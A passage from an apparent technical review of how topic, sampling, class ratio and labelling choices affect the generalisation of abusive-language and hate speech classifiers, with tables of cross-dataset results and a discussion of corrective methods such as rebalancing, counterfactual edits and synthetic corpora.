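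Kim and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the data. In 16% of the subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the dataset's comments that mentioned "mod". But the researchers had chosen the comments so that half were removed ones, whereas moderators remove only about 5% of comments on Reddit. A 90% removal rate in the balanced data means odds of 9 to 1. With a 5% removal rate overall, the odds would be 9 to 19, or a probability of about 32%. So in a subreddit near the 90% mark, most comments mentioning moderators probably stayed up. The classifiers learned from the balanced data, where the word was a much stronger sign of removal than on Reddit.

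## What tests across datasets show, and what else could explain them

The football and chess tests each covered one subject, whereas a cross-dataset test covers whatever subjects the second dataset contains. Classifiers usually score lower in cross-dataset tests than on test data from the dataset they were trained on, and topic bias is one of several possible reasons.

### Reading a table of training and test corpora

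Wiegand and colleagues trained FastText on each of their six corpora and tested it on the other five. Each row of the table is a training corpus, and each column is a test corpus. The diagonal shows the in-domain scores. All scores are F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Trained on | Wikipedia | Founta | Razavi | Warner | Waseem | Kumar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (Kaggle version) | 88.2 | 85.8 | 76.2 | 63.9 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
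| Founta | 84.7 | 87.3 | 70.1 | 66.1 | 64.8 | 61.3 |
| Razavi | 72.2 | 73.3 | 83.3 | 60.2 | 61.8 | 60.6 |
| Warner | 54.8 | 55.7 | 49.3 | 71.8 | 61.8 | 52.9 |
| Waseem | 61.2 | 60.9 | 53.0 | 61.7 | 80.5 | 55.2 |
| Kumar | 69.3 | 65.9 | 63.0 | 55.7 | 59.2 | 70.4 |

The Wikipedia classifier scores 62.5 on the Kumar corpus, 26 points below its in-domain score. Most of that gap reflects how hard the Kumar posts are to classify, since even a classifier trained on the Kumar corpus gets only 70.4 there. Comparing classifiers on the same test posts avoids this problem. The Wikipedia classifier scores eight points below the Kumar classifier on Kumar posts, while the Waseem classifier scores 27 points below the Wikipedia classifier on Wikipedia posts (61.2 against 88.2).

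A program that never flags anything would score about 47 on the Wikipedia corpus, because 90% of the comments are benign. The Warner classifier scored 54.8, only about seven points higher.

Classifiers trained on either the Wikipedia or the Founta corpus do almost as well on the other corpus as on the one they were trained on, although Founta comes from Twitter. The Waseem corpus also comes from Twitter, yet a classifier trained on it scores 26 points lower on Founta than one trained on Founta. A change of platform is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a large drop.

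Wiegand and colleagues attribute the pattern to sampling. Classifiers trained on the three corpora with boosted random sampling transfer fairly well between those corpora, and the classifier trained on the Waseem corpus loses its unusually high in-domain score when tested on other datasets, as expected if topic bias had inflated that score. But those three corpora also have the most explicit abuse, and insults are similar across datasets, which could produce the same pattern. The Kumar corpus doesn't fit the sampling explanation well, because it is topic-focused yet its classifier scores 69.3 on Wikipedia, only one point below its in-domain score.

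Karan and Šnajder (2018), in *Cross-Domain Detection of Abusive Language Online*, compared simple classifiers on nine corpora. They found that the classifiers failed to generalise to other corpora and that it was important to have at least some training data from the target corpus.

### Missed abuse or false alarms

In *Studying Generalisability across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck fine-tuned BERT on four Twitter corpora. The classifier trained on the Waseem corpus had a macro-averaged F1 of 0.53 on the Davidson corpus, while the one trained on Davidson had 0.94.

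The published accuracy of 56%, combined with the F1, implies that the Waseem classifier's errors on the Davidson tweets were mostly missed abuse, rather than false alarms as the football test might suggest. If 83% of the Davidson tweets are abusive, which is the share labelled either offensive or hate speech, the classifier missed about half of the abusive tweets and wrongly flagged about one in nine of the benign ones. The paper gives the abusive share as 77%, which matches the offensive tweets alone. With that share, the classifier would have missed 47% of the abuse and wrongly flagged 34% of the benign tweets. The false positive rate is therefore uncertain, but most of the errors are missed abuse in both calculations. That is plausible because only 17 racist tweets were still available in this copy of the Waseem corpus, so the classifier had learned about abuse almost entirely from sexist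 tweets.

Swamy and colleagues also published results for each class, and these do show false alarms. They trained a classifier on OLID, a corpus of 14,100 tweets labelled as offensive or not, and ran it on the other three corpora.

| Test class | Share flagged as offensive |
|---|---|
| Founta Abusive | 97% |
| Founta Hateful | 78% |
| Davidson offensive | 87% |
| Davidson hate speech | 84% |
| Waseem Sexist | 43% |
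| Founta Normal | 9% |
| Waseem Neither | 20% |
| Davidson Neither | 31% |

The same classifier's false positive rate on Twitter ranges from 9% to 31%, depending on how the researchers collected the benign tweets. Founta's benign tweets come largely from a random sample, while the others come from searches for contentious terms or for words in a hate speech lexicon. Swamy and colleagues note that some of Davidson's benign tweets contain profanity. Some of the flagged tweets in the Waseem corpus may in fact be abusive, since its "neither" class can contain other kinds of abuse. A low false positive rate on ordinary tweets therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate on tweets that involve the subjects and words that attract abuse.

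### Does more benign data hurt?

Swamy and colleagues found that classifiers trained on datasets with a larger share of abuse tended to generalise better, and warned that adding benign posts to imitate real platforms may do harm. This fits poorly with the usual account of topic bias, which holds that narrow benign classes cause false alarms and so implies that adding varied benign posts should help.

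Swamy and colleagues' main example is the Davidson corpus. The classifier trained on it scored 0.69 on the Waseem corpus, ahead of those trained on OLID (0.63) and Founta (0.60). It had no such advantage on the other test sets. The Davidson and OLID classifiers both scored 0.92 on Founta, although only a third of OLID is abusive, and the Founta classifier beat the Davidson one on OLID, 0.74 to 0.68. Swamy and colleagues add that Karan and Šnajder's results show a similar trend for two corpora that are more than half abusive. One of these is the Kumar corpus, and its high share of abuse may help explain why the classifier trained on it did well on Wikipedia.

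None of these comparisons changes only the class ratio. When Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko varied only that ratio, extra benign comments reduced false alarms but increased missed abuse. So the evidence that benign data harms generalisation mainly concerns F1 on test sets where at least a quarter of the posts are abusive.

### Two corpora on the same subject

In *What Did You Learn To Hate?*, Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues (2023) compared two general corpora, Founta and Davidson, with corpora about hatred of particular targets (women, immigrants, or racial and religious groups). The latter included HatEval and Waseem, which they split by target. To reduce differences in definition, they kept hateful and benign tweets and left out those labelled merely offensive or abusive.

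Their classifiers transferred poorly between targets. T5, a language model that writes out its label as text, scored 85.8 on Waseem's sexism subset when trained on it, but 44.9 when trained on the two subsets about race and immigration. A program that never flagged anything would score about 44. The second classifier apparently recognised almost none of the sexism, so here too the drop comes mainly from missed abuse.

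Training on a general corpus worked better but could still produce lower scores than in-domain training. The Founta classifier scored 59.1 on the sexism subset and 72.7 on Waseem's racism subset, where the in-domain score was 87.0. On HatEval's immigrant subset, however, the Founta classifier scored 64.5 and the in-domain classifier only 38.7. Bourgeade and colleagues attribute this to a difference between HatEval's official training and test sets. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) notes that tweets with certain hashtags or terms have different rates of hate labels in the two sets. Even an in-domain test can therefore involve a shift between training and test data, and the in-domain classifier does not always score highest on its own dataset.

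Bourgeade and colleagues then tested the T5 classifiers on implicit hate, using tweets that another team had labelled with the group each one attacked. The table gives the share of these tweets that each classifier flagged.

| Target of the implicit hate | Tweets | Trained on HatEval, immigrants | Trained on Waseem, racism | Trained on Founta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 801 | 70% | 40% | 82% |
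| Black people | 1,391 | 52% | 2% | 79% |
| Immigrants and refugees | 1,386 | 67% | 1% | 47% |
| Gender | 58 | 26% | 5% | 41% |

Bourgeade and colleagues grouped the HatEval and Waseem subsets under the same topic, race, but the two subsets produced very different classifiers. One account wrote nearly all the racist tweets in the Waseem subset, and their most typical words concern Islam. The classifier trained on them caught a fair amount of implicit hate against Muslims but almost none against Black people or immigrants.

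This test contains only abusive tweets, so it measures missed abuse, and a program that flagged everything would score 100%. The classifier trained on HatEval may lead partly because it flags more tweets overall. In the HatEval subset, 40% of tweets are hateful, compared with 15% in the Waseem subset, and the HatEval classifier's in-domain score suggests that it separated hateful from benign tweets poorly. But the share of hateful tweets cannot explain the contrast within the Waseem column, where the same classifier caught 40% of one kind of hate and 2% of another, a far wider gap than for the other two classifiers. The most likely reason is the subject of the training tweets.

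### Separating the causes

Two corpora nearly always differ in several ways at once. Definitions of abuse can also differ between papers that use the same posts. Swamy and colleagues counted the offensive tweets in Davidson's corpus as abusive, which makes 83% of the corpus abusive. Bourgeade and colleagues left those tweets out, which reduces the share to 26%. *Self-Train, Then Buy* counts an offensive tweet as hateful if at least one labeller called it hate speech and leaves out the other offensive tweets, which implies a share of about 53%. Scores reported "on Davidson" may therefore come from three different tasks.

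Differences in how datasets define abuse can also create apparent false positives. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) predicts that classifiers trained on general corpora will produce many false positives on implicit hate datasets, because those datasets put explicit abuse in the negative class. A classifier that flags an open insult in such a dataset is scored as wrong, even though most moderators would accept its decision.

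Class ratios vary widely too. The sixteen corpora in *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) include one with 12% hateful posts and another with 59%. The ratio in the test set changes F1 even if the classifier's error rates stay the same, as the results of Ren and colleagues illustrate. Their classifier scored 0.795 on OLID and 0.431 on the English part of MLMA, a multilingual hate speech corpus. They attribute the drop mainly to different labelling standards.

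About a third of the tweets in OLID are offensive, and the classifier caught 67.9% of those in the test set. Its F1 implies that it wrongly flagged about 10% of the benign ones. In the MLMA test posts, 88% are offensive. With the same two error rates, the classifier's F1 there would be about 0.61, because the missed offensive posts would outnumber the benign ones and sharply lower the F1 of the benign class. Class proportions alone could account for about half of the drop. Differences in labelling standards, subjects and other factors would account for the rest.

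The share of implicit abuse matters because classifiers trained on one corpus recognise insults in another more easily than they recognise stereotypes. Bourgeade and colleagues report that two studies by Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020 and 2021) concluded that toxicity, abuse and offensiveness generalise better than hate speech because particular words often express them. The same studies also found that the choice of model and its in-domain performance were important factors.

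To isolate one cause, researchers have to change it and keep the others fixed. The table lists a suitable study design for each cause and the closest example among the studies discussed so far.

| Possible cause | Design that isolates it | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of abuse | Label the same posts under two definitions | The versions of the Davidson corpus, though these also drop posts |
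| Class ratio | Resample one corpus to several ratios | Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko |
| Implicit abuse | Score explicit and implicit abuse separately, against the same benign posts | Nejadgholi and colleagues, with two test collections |
| Platform | Apply the same sampling, dates and labelling rules to two sites | Razo and Kübler, with different labelling rules |
| Period | Train on earlier posts and test on later ones from the same site | Justen and colleagues |
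| Subject | Vary the topics within one corpus at a fixed size and class ratio | Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko |

A study that reports only F1 can't show whether a classifier's errors are false alarms or missed abuse, even if its design isolates the cause of those errors. A test for false alarms also needs to report the false positive rate, preferably for each topic.

### Changing only the target group

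Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, nearly isolated one part of subject matter, the group under attack. They built ten corpora, each about a different group, such as women, Muslims and Arabs, or Jews. Each corpus was 30% hateful and drew equal amounts of hate speech from the same four datasets, which kept the mix of platforms and labelling rules the same. They trained a DistilBERT model, a smaller version of BERT, on each corpus and tested each model on all ten.

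F1 on the hateful class was often above 70 when the training and test groups matched and below 40 when they did not. Classifiers transferred better between groups in the same category, such as race or religion. Those trained on hatred over race or religion did particularly badly on hatred over gender and sexuality.

Differences in platform, definition or class ratio are unlikely to explain these drops. The corpora varied in size, from 1,816 training posts about Christians to 27,960 about women. Yoder and colleagues also duplicated some posts to fill their quotas, and if copies landed in both the training and test parts, the matched scores are somewhat too high. Neither flaw seems large enough to explain a loss of 30 points or more.

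The experiment shows that a classifier trained on hate speech against one group learns little about hate speech against another. It is weaker evidence about incidental subjects such as football, because the target of an attack is part of what makes it hateful. The F1 scores also do not show how many harmless posts the classifiers flagged.

### Large drops within a single corpus

A classifier can also fail badly when its training and test data come from the same corpus. Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, fine-tuned language models on a Reddit corpus and on HateXplain. They clustered the posts by the models' internal representations and used a set of neighbouring clusters, far from the rest, as the test set. They trained new models on the remaining posts, with the same class proportions in the training and test sets.

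On the Reddit corpus, F1 for the hateful class fell from about 82 with random splits to mostly between 0 and 25 with the new splits. On HateXplain, macro-averaged F1 fell by around 36 points, to random guessing or below. Models trained on the new splits still did well on a separate random sample, so they had not simply failed to learn the task.

Züfle and colleagues looked for properties of the splits that correlated with the size of the drop. In HateXplain, the number of target groups under-represented in the training part did not correlate significantly with the drop (0.21). The number of under-represented keyword categories, such as religion or gender, correlated moderately with it in the Reddit corpus (0.47) and more weakly in HateXplain (0.32). In HateXplain, the drop was also larger when the two parts shared less vocabulary. No single property explained the results in both corpora.

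This is a reason not to read every large drop as topic bias. Züfle and colleagues also tried clustering the models' representations from before fine-tuning, which tend to group texts by source and subject, but found that the splits were challenging only when they used the fine-tuned representations. If subjects were the main difficulty in these corpora, the earlier representations should have produced challenging splits too.

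This objection has limits. Fine-tuned representations mostly reflect how a model separates the classes. In one HateXplain split, the test posts lay between the regions for hateful and harmless posts, so they were probably borderline cases. Such a split approximates the worst case rather than an ordinary move from one site to another. Both corpora also came from searches for hate keywords, so they may have contained too few harmless subjects for differences in subject to matter much.

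### Transfer between languages

Newer and larger models still lose accuracy when tested on datasets they weren't trained on. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-3-8B on hate speech corpora in 14 languages and tested each classifier on all 14. They balanced the classes and used about 10,000 posts per language where the data allowed.

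The classifier trained on English scored 78 on French, 74 on Spanish and 69 on German, compared with 94, 90 and 90 for classifiers trained on those languages. Some pairs did far worse, such as Chinese to Arabic at 38, while others lost almost nothing. A classifier trained on Indonesian scored 79 on Persian, one point below a classifier trained on the much smaller Persian corpus.

Across the language pairs, scores rose with linguistic similarity (a rank correlation of 0.46) and with the overlap between collection periods (0.35). Difference in corpus size had a weak negative correlation with scores (−0.19). Linguistic similarity, the strongest of these factors, accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in rank. It also partly coincides with the overlap in collection periods, since English, French, Spanish and German are similar languages and their data all come from one compilation covering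 2016 to 2023, so their collection periods match exactly.

Bokaei and colleagues list topics, platforms and labelling rules among the factors they controlled only partly, so their study could not measure how much topic bias contributed. After reading examples, they judged that explicit hate transfers best and that shared topics are not enough for good transfer. For instance, the English and French corpora contain religious and political hate, but Arabic and Urdu data helped more in detecting such hate in Persian.

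### Random samples of real posts

All the tests described so far use collections in which abuse is far more common than on a real platform. For *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues tested publicly available classifiers on 240,000 random tweets from a single day. Average precision, which summarises a classifier's precision across all levels of recall, was 9.4% on the random tweets, 40% on existing research datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short test cases for known difficulties.

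Part of the fall from 40% to 9.4% comes from the rarity of hateful posts in *HateDay*, rather than from worse classification. A program that ranked posts at random would have an average precision equal to the share of hateful posts, which averaged 0.7% in *HateDay* and is usually far higher in research datasets. A score of 9.4% is therefore well above chance, but it is still poor for moderation. The best classifier could not reach both precision and recall above 50% at the same threshold in any of the twelve languages and countries.

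The larger 2026 study by Tonneau and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how many of the tweets shown to moderators would be hateful. On average, the best specialised classifier for each language ranked half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of all tweets. With 0.29% of tweets hateful, about one in 22 of those top-ranked tweets would be hateful (a precision of 4.5%), even though the false positive rate would be only about 3%. GPT-5.1, prompted without examples, caught much of the hate but also had very low precision.

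Offensive language that did not attack a protected group caused the most false alarms, making up 38% of the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores. Other errors involved tweets that quoted hateful remarks or whose meaning depended on context. Precision on random tweets is therefore low mostly because hateful tweets are rare and hard to distinguish from offensive ones, so low precision is weak evidence of topic bias.

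Topic may still contribute to false positives. One neutral tweet with a high score in *HateDay* was a reply about "illegal migrants" that could not be judged without the rest of the conversation. The *HateDay* tweets are public, so researchers could test for topic bias on a realistic mix of subjects by sorting the neutral tweets by topic and comparing their false positive rates.

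## Correcting the training data

Researchers can correct a skewed corpus by removing posts on over-represented subjects, adding posts on under-represented ones, or changing how they collect posts. Each method requires some prior knowledge of the skew, and each can introduce a new skew.

### Removing posts

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko removed the platform-specific comments from the Wikipedia corpus in two ways. In one version they dropped only the Normal comments on those topics, and in the other they dropped the Toxic ones as well. They fine-tuned BERT on each version and tested it on the same tweets as before. The table gives the share of each class that the classifier got right, followed by the macro-averaged F1.

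| Test data | Full corpus | Without platform-specific Normal comments | Without any platform-specific comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta Abusive | 94% | 96% | 95% |
| Founta Hateful | 62% | 67% | 65% |
| Waseem Sexist | 26% | 30% | 28% |
| Waseem Racist | 35% | 40% | 32% |
| Founta Normal | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| F1, all tweets | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| F1, Wikipedia comments | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

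Dropping the Normal comments also changed the class ratio, from about nine Normal comments per Toxic one to about four. In the ratio experiment, a smaller Normal class made the classifier catch more abuse but raise more false alarms. The new ratio could therefore explain some of the gains on the abusive classes, but not the gain on Normal tweets, where the ratio alone should have lowered accuracy. Training on a random sample of Normal comments of the same size would have shown how much of the extra abuse caught was due to the topics.

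The gain on Normal tweets is small, and because both percentages are rounded, it could be anything from almost nothing to two points. But even one point would matter to a moderator. Suppose 1% of posts are abusive, all like those in Founta's Abusive class. Out of 10,000 posts, the original classifier would flag 94 abusive ones and 396 harmless ones, a precision of 19%. The classifier trained without the platform-specific Normal comments would flag 96 and 297, a precision of 24%, so about three in four flags would still be wrong.

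Dropping every platform-specific comment doesn't require labels, so researchers can fit the topic model first and pay to label only the comments they keep. The platform-specific topics cover 54% of the corpus and ten workers judged each comment, so this would have saved about 860,000 judgments. But the classifier caught 32% of the racist tweets instead of 35%, a difference of about 60 tweets, nearly all of them from the same account.

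The two versions also leave different skews. In the full corpus, general topics are twice as common in Toxic comments as in Normal ones. Removing all platform-specific comments leaves general topics at 59% of the Toxic class and 57% of the Normal class, so they are almost useless for telling the classes apart. Removing only the Normal platform-specific comments leaves about 2,800 Toxic comments on those topics and no Normal ones, so a classifier could learn to treat Wikipedia's vocabulary as a sign of abuse.

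F1 on Wikipedia comments did not fall in either version, perhaps because BERT relied mostly on insults. But anyone planning to use the first version on Wikipedia should also check its false positive rate there.

To remove posts this way, researchers have to judge which subjects are peculiar to the source and rare on the platform where they will use the classifier. They can easily remove too much, for example by dropping the topic about universities, law and science in the platform-specific group. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko also suggest keeping only some of the posts on an over-represented subject, such as a burst of messages about a celebrity.

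### Adding harmless posts with identity words

Removing posts doesn't help much if the corpus has too few harmless examples of a subject. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found this problem with identity words, or words for groups of people. A neural network they had trained on 127,820 Wikipedia comments gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

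The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, the chance that a comment containing the word was toxic was 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005, or about 58%. That is enough for a classifier with a 50% threshold to label a comment toxic from that word alone. The same calculation for "black", which appeared in 0.7% of toxic comments and 0.6% of all comments, gives 11%, close to the 9.6% average.

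Dixon and colleagues added harmless text until the toxic share for each badly skewed word matched that of the whole corpus. If a word occurs in n comments, of which a are toxic, and the overall toxic share is p, the number of harmless texts to add is

x = a/p − n

For "gay", a is about 370 and n about 640, so x is roughly 3,200. They balanced the data separately for comments of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and their network was sensitive to length. In all, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless. When they had 1,000 passages checked, 99.5% were harmless.

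As a control, they trained another network with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles. They trained each version ten times and tested it on ordinary Wikipedia comments and on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic. They made these sentences by putting identity words into templates such as "I am a … person, ask me anything". The scores are average AUCs.

| Training data | Wikipedia comments | Template sentences |
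|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| With random passages | 0.957 | 0.946 |
| With balanced passages | 0.959 | 0.960 |

Adding the balanced passages reduced the share of template sentence pairs in which a harmless sentence scored above a toxic one from 4.8% to 4.0%, with almost no loss in performance on ordinary comments. The control did not help on the template sentences, so the improvement probably did not come just from adding more harmless text.

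AUC doesn't show which words cause the errors, so Dixon and colleagues also compared the false positive rate for each word t with the rate for all the template sentences:

false positive equality difference = the sum of |FPR − FPRₜ| over all words

Suppose a classifier is tested on equal numbers of harmless sentences for each of three words, and it wrongly flags 40% of the sentences with the first word and 10% of those with each of the others. The overall rate is 20%, so the equality difference is 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.40. If the rate for the first word falls to 25%, the overall rate is 15% and the difference is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.20. A classifier that wrongly flagged half the sentences for every word would score 0, so the measure is only useful alongside the overall false positive rate.

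The balanced passages reduced the equality difference from 74.1 to 52.9, a drop of less than a third, while the random ones raised it to 77.7. With about 50 words, a single classifier could not score above about 50, so these figures are probably totals over the ten training runs. If so, the average gap between a word's false positive rate and the overall rate fell from about 15 percentage points to 11.

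### The same remedy on real comments

Jigsaw later used this remedy in its Perspective service. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) compares the service's first toxicity model with its sixth, which had received the extra text. One measure is the probability that a harmless text about a group gets a lower toxicity score than a toxic text that doesn't mention the group. On template sentences, this rose from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay" and from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual". The 0.43 means that the first model gave the harmless sentence the higher score more than half the time.

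The improvement was smaller on real comments, which people had labelled for toxicity and for the groups mentioned. On comments under 100 characters, the length of most of the added text, results improved for most groups. They changed much less when Borkan and colleagues included longer comments. Even on short comments, results did not improve for groups for which Jigsaw had added no text, such as Black and Asian people. Other changes between the two models could have contributed to the gains, but the gains closely match the groups and comment lengths for which Jigsaw added text.

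This remedy therefore depends on a list of words prepared in advance. Dixon and colleagues compiled theirs, 51 identity words, by hand. "Football" would not be on such a list unless someone had already noticed that it caused false alarms. The added text can also introduce its own bias. Encyclopaedia articles rarely sound like comments, so a network might learn that identity words are harmless only in formal prose. However, results also improved on the template sentences, which are informal, and this suggests that such learning was not the main effect.

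Balancing also removes real correlations. In the comments that Borkan and colleagues collected, 28% of those that mentioned gay or lesbian people were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. A classifier trained to treat these mentions as neutral can't use that correlation, so it may miss some abuse, but it wrongly flags fewer people for describing themselves.

### Choosing subjects instead of slurs

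Researchers can also try to limit the skew when they collect posts. For the GOTHate corpus, Kulkarni, Masud and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Hate Speech Benchmarks*, chose seven subjects and collected tweets about each without searching for abusive words, a method they call neutral seeding. The corpus has 51,367 tweets in English, Hindi and a mixture of the two, each labelled as hateful, offensive, provocative or neutral.

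| Subject | Tweets | Hateful | Hateful or offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Never Trump" campaign | 2,257 | 0.2% | 12% |
| Brexit | 8,127 | 0.5% | 7% |
| Umar Khalid, an Indian activist | 5,475 | 1.3% | 46% |
| Demonetisation in India | 6,578 | 8.7% | 23% |
| Delhi riots | 16,858 | 8.9% | 21% |
| "Hindu Lives Matter" | 3,299 | 10.4% | 17% |
| Northeast Delhi riots | 8,773 | 13.5% | 32% |

Every subject has at least 1,400 neutral tweets, so a classifier is trained on plenty of harmless discussion of each. This is the main advantage over searching for slurs. But the subject is still a strong clue to whether a tweet is hateful, since a tweet about the Northeast Delhi riots is almost 30 times as likely to be hateful as one about Brexit. These rates may be accurate for Twitter at the time, in which case a classifier can reasonably use the subject as a clue until the debate about it changes.

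Kulkarni and colleagues warn that earlier neutrally seeded corpora focused on controversial events or particular targets, which may introduce topic bias and inflate scores. Their own corpus may have the same problem, because all seven of its subjects are political disputes. No tweets were collected about sport, cooking or chess, so a classifier trained on the corpus could misjudge tweets on those subjects.

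The classes in GOTHate share more vocabulary than those in most corpora. Kulkarni and colleagues measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if every word is equally frequent in both classes. The divergence between hateful and neutral tweets was 0.118 in GOTHate, compared with 0.319 in the Founta corpus and 0.347 in the Davidson corpus. Part of the difference comes from insults, which are more common in the other two corpora, so a low divergence doesn't prove that topics are balanced between the classes.

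They also trained simple classifiers on GOTHate and on two other corpora with Indian subject matter, RETINA and HASOC 2019. On HASOC, the classifier trained on GOTHate had an AUC of 0.61 and the one trained on RETINA had 0.52. On RETINA, the classifier trained on GOTHate had 0.65 and the one trained on HASOC had 0.58. GOTHate was the better training set in both comparisons, but all four scores are too close to chance for the classifiers to be very useful.

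### Limiting authors and subjects

Capping the number of posts per author prevents one person's favourite subjects from dominating a class. The cap requires author names or account numbers, and it can show how little independent data there is. With a cap of 50 tweets per account, the racist class of the Waseem corpus would shrink from more than 1,900 tweets to about 70.

Capping the number of posts per subject is less reliable, because all 100 posts kept about football could be abusive. The limit has to apply to each subject within each class, which means labelling posts before deciding which to keep. For the football hashtag in the earlier example, labelling a random sample of the platform's other football posts would be a better correction. Another keyword search would over-represent posts containing its search words, a problem that *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection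 in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) reports for a Tigrinya corpus.

### Combining corpora

Combining corpora with different skews may dilute each skew. Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, merged the English tweets from 13 datasets into a collection of 83,230, a third of them hateful. They fine-tuned four language models on the mixture and on single corpora, then averaged the macro F1 over twelve test sets. To separate the effects of variety and size, they also drew a sample from the mixture that was the same size as the best single corpus.

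| Model | Best single corpus | Mixture, same size | Whole mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 58.3 | 68.6 | 70.1 |
| TimeLMs | 61.0 | 64.0 | 70.7 |
| RoBERTa | 60.1 | 62.8 | 69.7 |
| BERT | 57.2 | 61.4 | 67.9 |

At the same size, the mixture scored three to ten points higher than the single corpora. Variety therefore seems to help, although the small mixtures also had classes of equal size, which the single corpora did not. The mixture also has an advantage because it contains training posts from all twelve corpora used for testing. Each test is therefore partly in-domain for the mixture, while a model trained on one corpus is in-domain on only one test.

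*Fight Fire with Fire* (2021) avoided this by training on four corpora and testing on a fifth. Training on all four generally worked better than training on any one of them, which is stronger evidence that mixing corpora helps on unfamiliar data.

Merging can also create a skew that no single corpus had. The corpus of prejudice against East Asians originally had 20,000 tweets. It contributes 3,727 hateful tweets and 105 harmless ones to the merged collection, so 97% of its remaining tweets are hateful. Most of the harmless discussion of China and the pandemic was presumably lost when Antypas and Camacho-Collados converted the labels. Another corpus contributes 5,392 hateful tweets and no harmless ones. Researchers need to count the classes in each source after merging to find such gaps.

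Some false alarms on contentious subjects remained. The best model trained on the mixture flagged a tweet labeled harmless that said only "Meanwhile in Spain" followed by an anti-immigration hashtag. Training on the mixture did correct errors on friendly birthday messages containing swear words, which a model trained on HateXplain alone had classified as sexist.

Researchers who combine datasets also have to reconcile their definitions of abuse. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* merges hateful, offensive and abusive posts into one class and acknowledges that this may conflate different things. Combining datasets this way can reduce topic bias while increasing task formulation bias.

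### Editing posts to reverse their label

Another method is to train the classifier on pairs of posts that share a subject but have opposite labels. An editor makes the smallest change that turns an abusive post into a harmless one, or the reverse. Researchers call the edited post a counterfactual example. If a sexist tweet about a football commentator and its harmless version both mention football, the classifier can't use that word to tell them apart.

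Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested whether such pairs reduce false alarms. They trained BERT either on original posts alone or on a mix of original and edited posts, then tested it on tweets that contained identity words, taken from other corpora.

| Task | Training posts | F1 | False positive rate | Abuse missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
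| Hate speech | Original | 0.60 | 36% | 44% |
| Hate speech | Original and edited | 0.65 | 43% | 24% |
| Sexism | Original | 0.57 | 16% | 64% |
| Sexism | Original and edited | 0.65 | 37% | 33% |

The edited posts raised F1 in both tasks, but they also raised the false positive rate, which more than doubled for sexism. The likely reason is the choice of edits. If an editor makes "women can't drive" harmless by changing "women" to "toddlers", the pair differs only in the identity word, so the classifier learns to treat "women" as a sign of abuse. Changing "can't" to "can" would teach it to use what the sentence claims about women.

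The results for different kinds of edit partly support this explanation. On HateCheck, classifiers trained only on edits to identity words had the highest false positive rates, and adding other kinds of edit lowered those rates. Training on the full set of hate speech edits, more than half of which changed emotional words, lowered BERT's false positive rate on HateCheck from 24% to 8%. Editors therefore need to know which part of a post makes it abusive, and to vary what they change.

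Writing pairs by hand is slow, so Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, compared human edits with those of three language models. Human edits gave the best results on unfamiliar hate speech data, and ChatGPT's were close behind. For sexism, a mixture of human and automatic edits worked best. The other two models often changed too little to reverse the label, which put mislabelled posts into the training data. Sen and colleagues conclude that people need to check automatic edits. They compared F1 scores, not false positive rates.

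Editors can also write harmless examples of the kinds that classifiers are known to mistake for abuse. The instructions in *Learning from the Worst* (2020) call for posts that quote hateful remarks in order to reject them, and for posts that use "black" as a colour, such as a remark about a black cat. Colour examples like this might have prevented some of the false alarms on chess.

A simpler edit swaps one group's name for another and keeps the label, so that the training data contains the same statement about several groups. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) used this method with a hand-made list, which left out groups considered irrelevant to hate speech in the Netherlands, such as Sikhs. The swaps do not help groups missing from such a list.

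### Generating a balanced corpus

Researchers can also use language models to write new posts, which lets them set the number of posts for each subject and class. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) found that adding balanced synthetic posts helped classifiers handle expressions that were not in their training data, without lowering in-domain performance.

*PersonaHate* describes an entire training set made this way. Eight language models received descriptions of imaginary speakers and instructions to write monologues with positive or negative views of 34 identity groups. Six automatic judges labelled the 791,283 usable texts, and a text counted as hateful if at least four judges labelled it hateful. The training set contains 67,452 of the usable texts, with up to 1,000 hateful texts and an equal number of harmless ones for each group, so the group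 discussed doesn't help predict the label.

More varied training data improved results even when the amount of data stayed the same. A classifier trained on 2,000 texts covering one group and generated by one model had an average F1 of 64.5 on four outside benchmarks, compared with 72.6 when the 2,000 texts covered all 34 groups and came from eight models.

Further training on the full set raised the average F1 of all eight existing models in the study. Llama-3.1-8B, the largest, rose from 70.7 to 78.4 and improved on every benchmark. The results for the four smaller classifiers are less convincing, because each improved most on the one benchmark written by language models and scored lower than before on at least one of the three written by humans.

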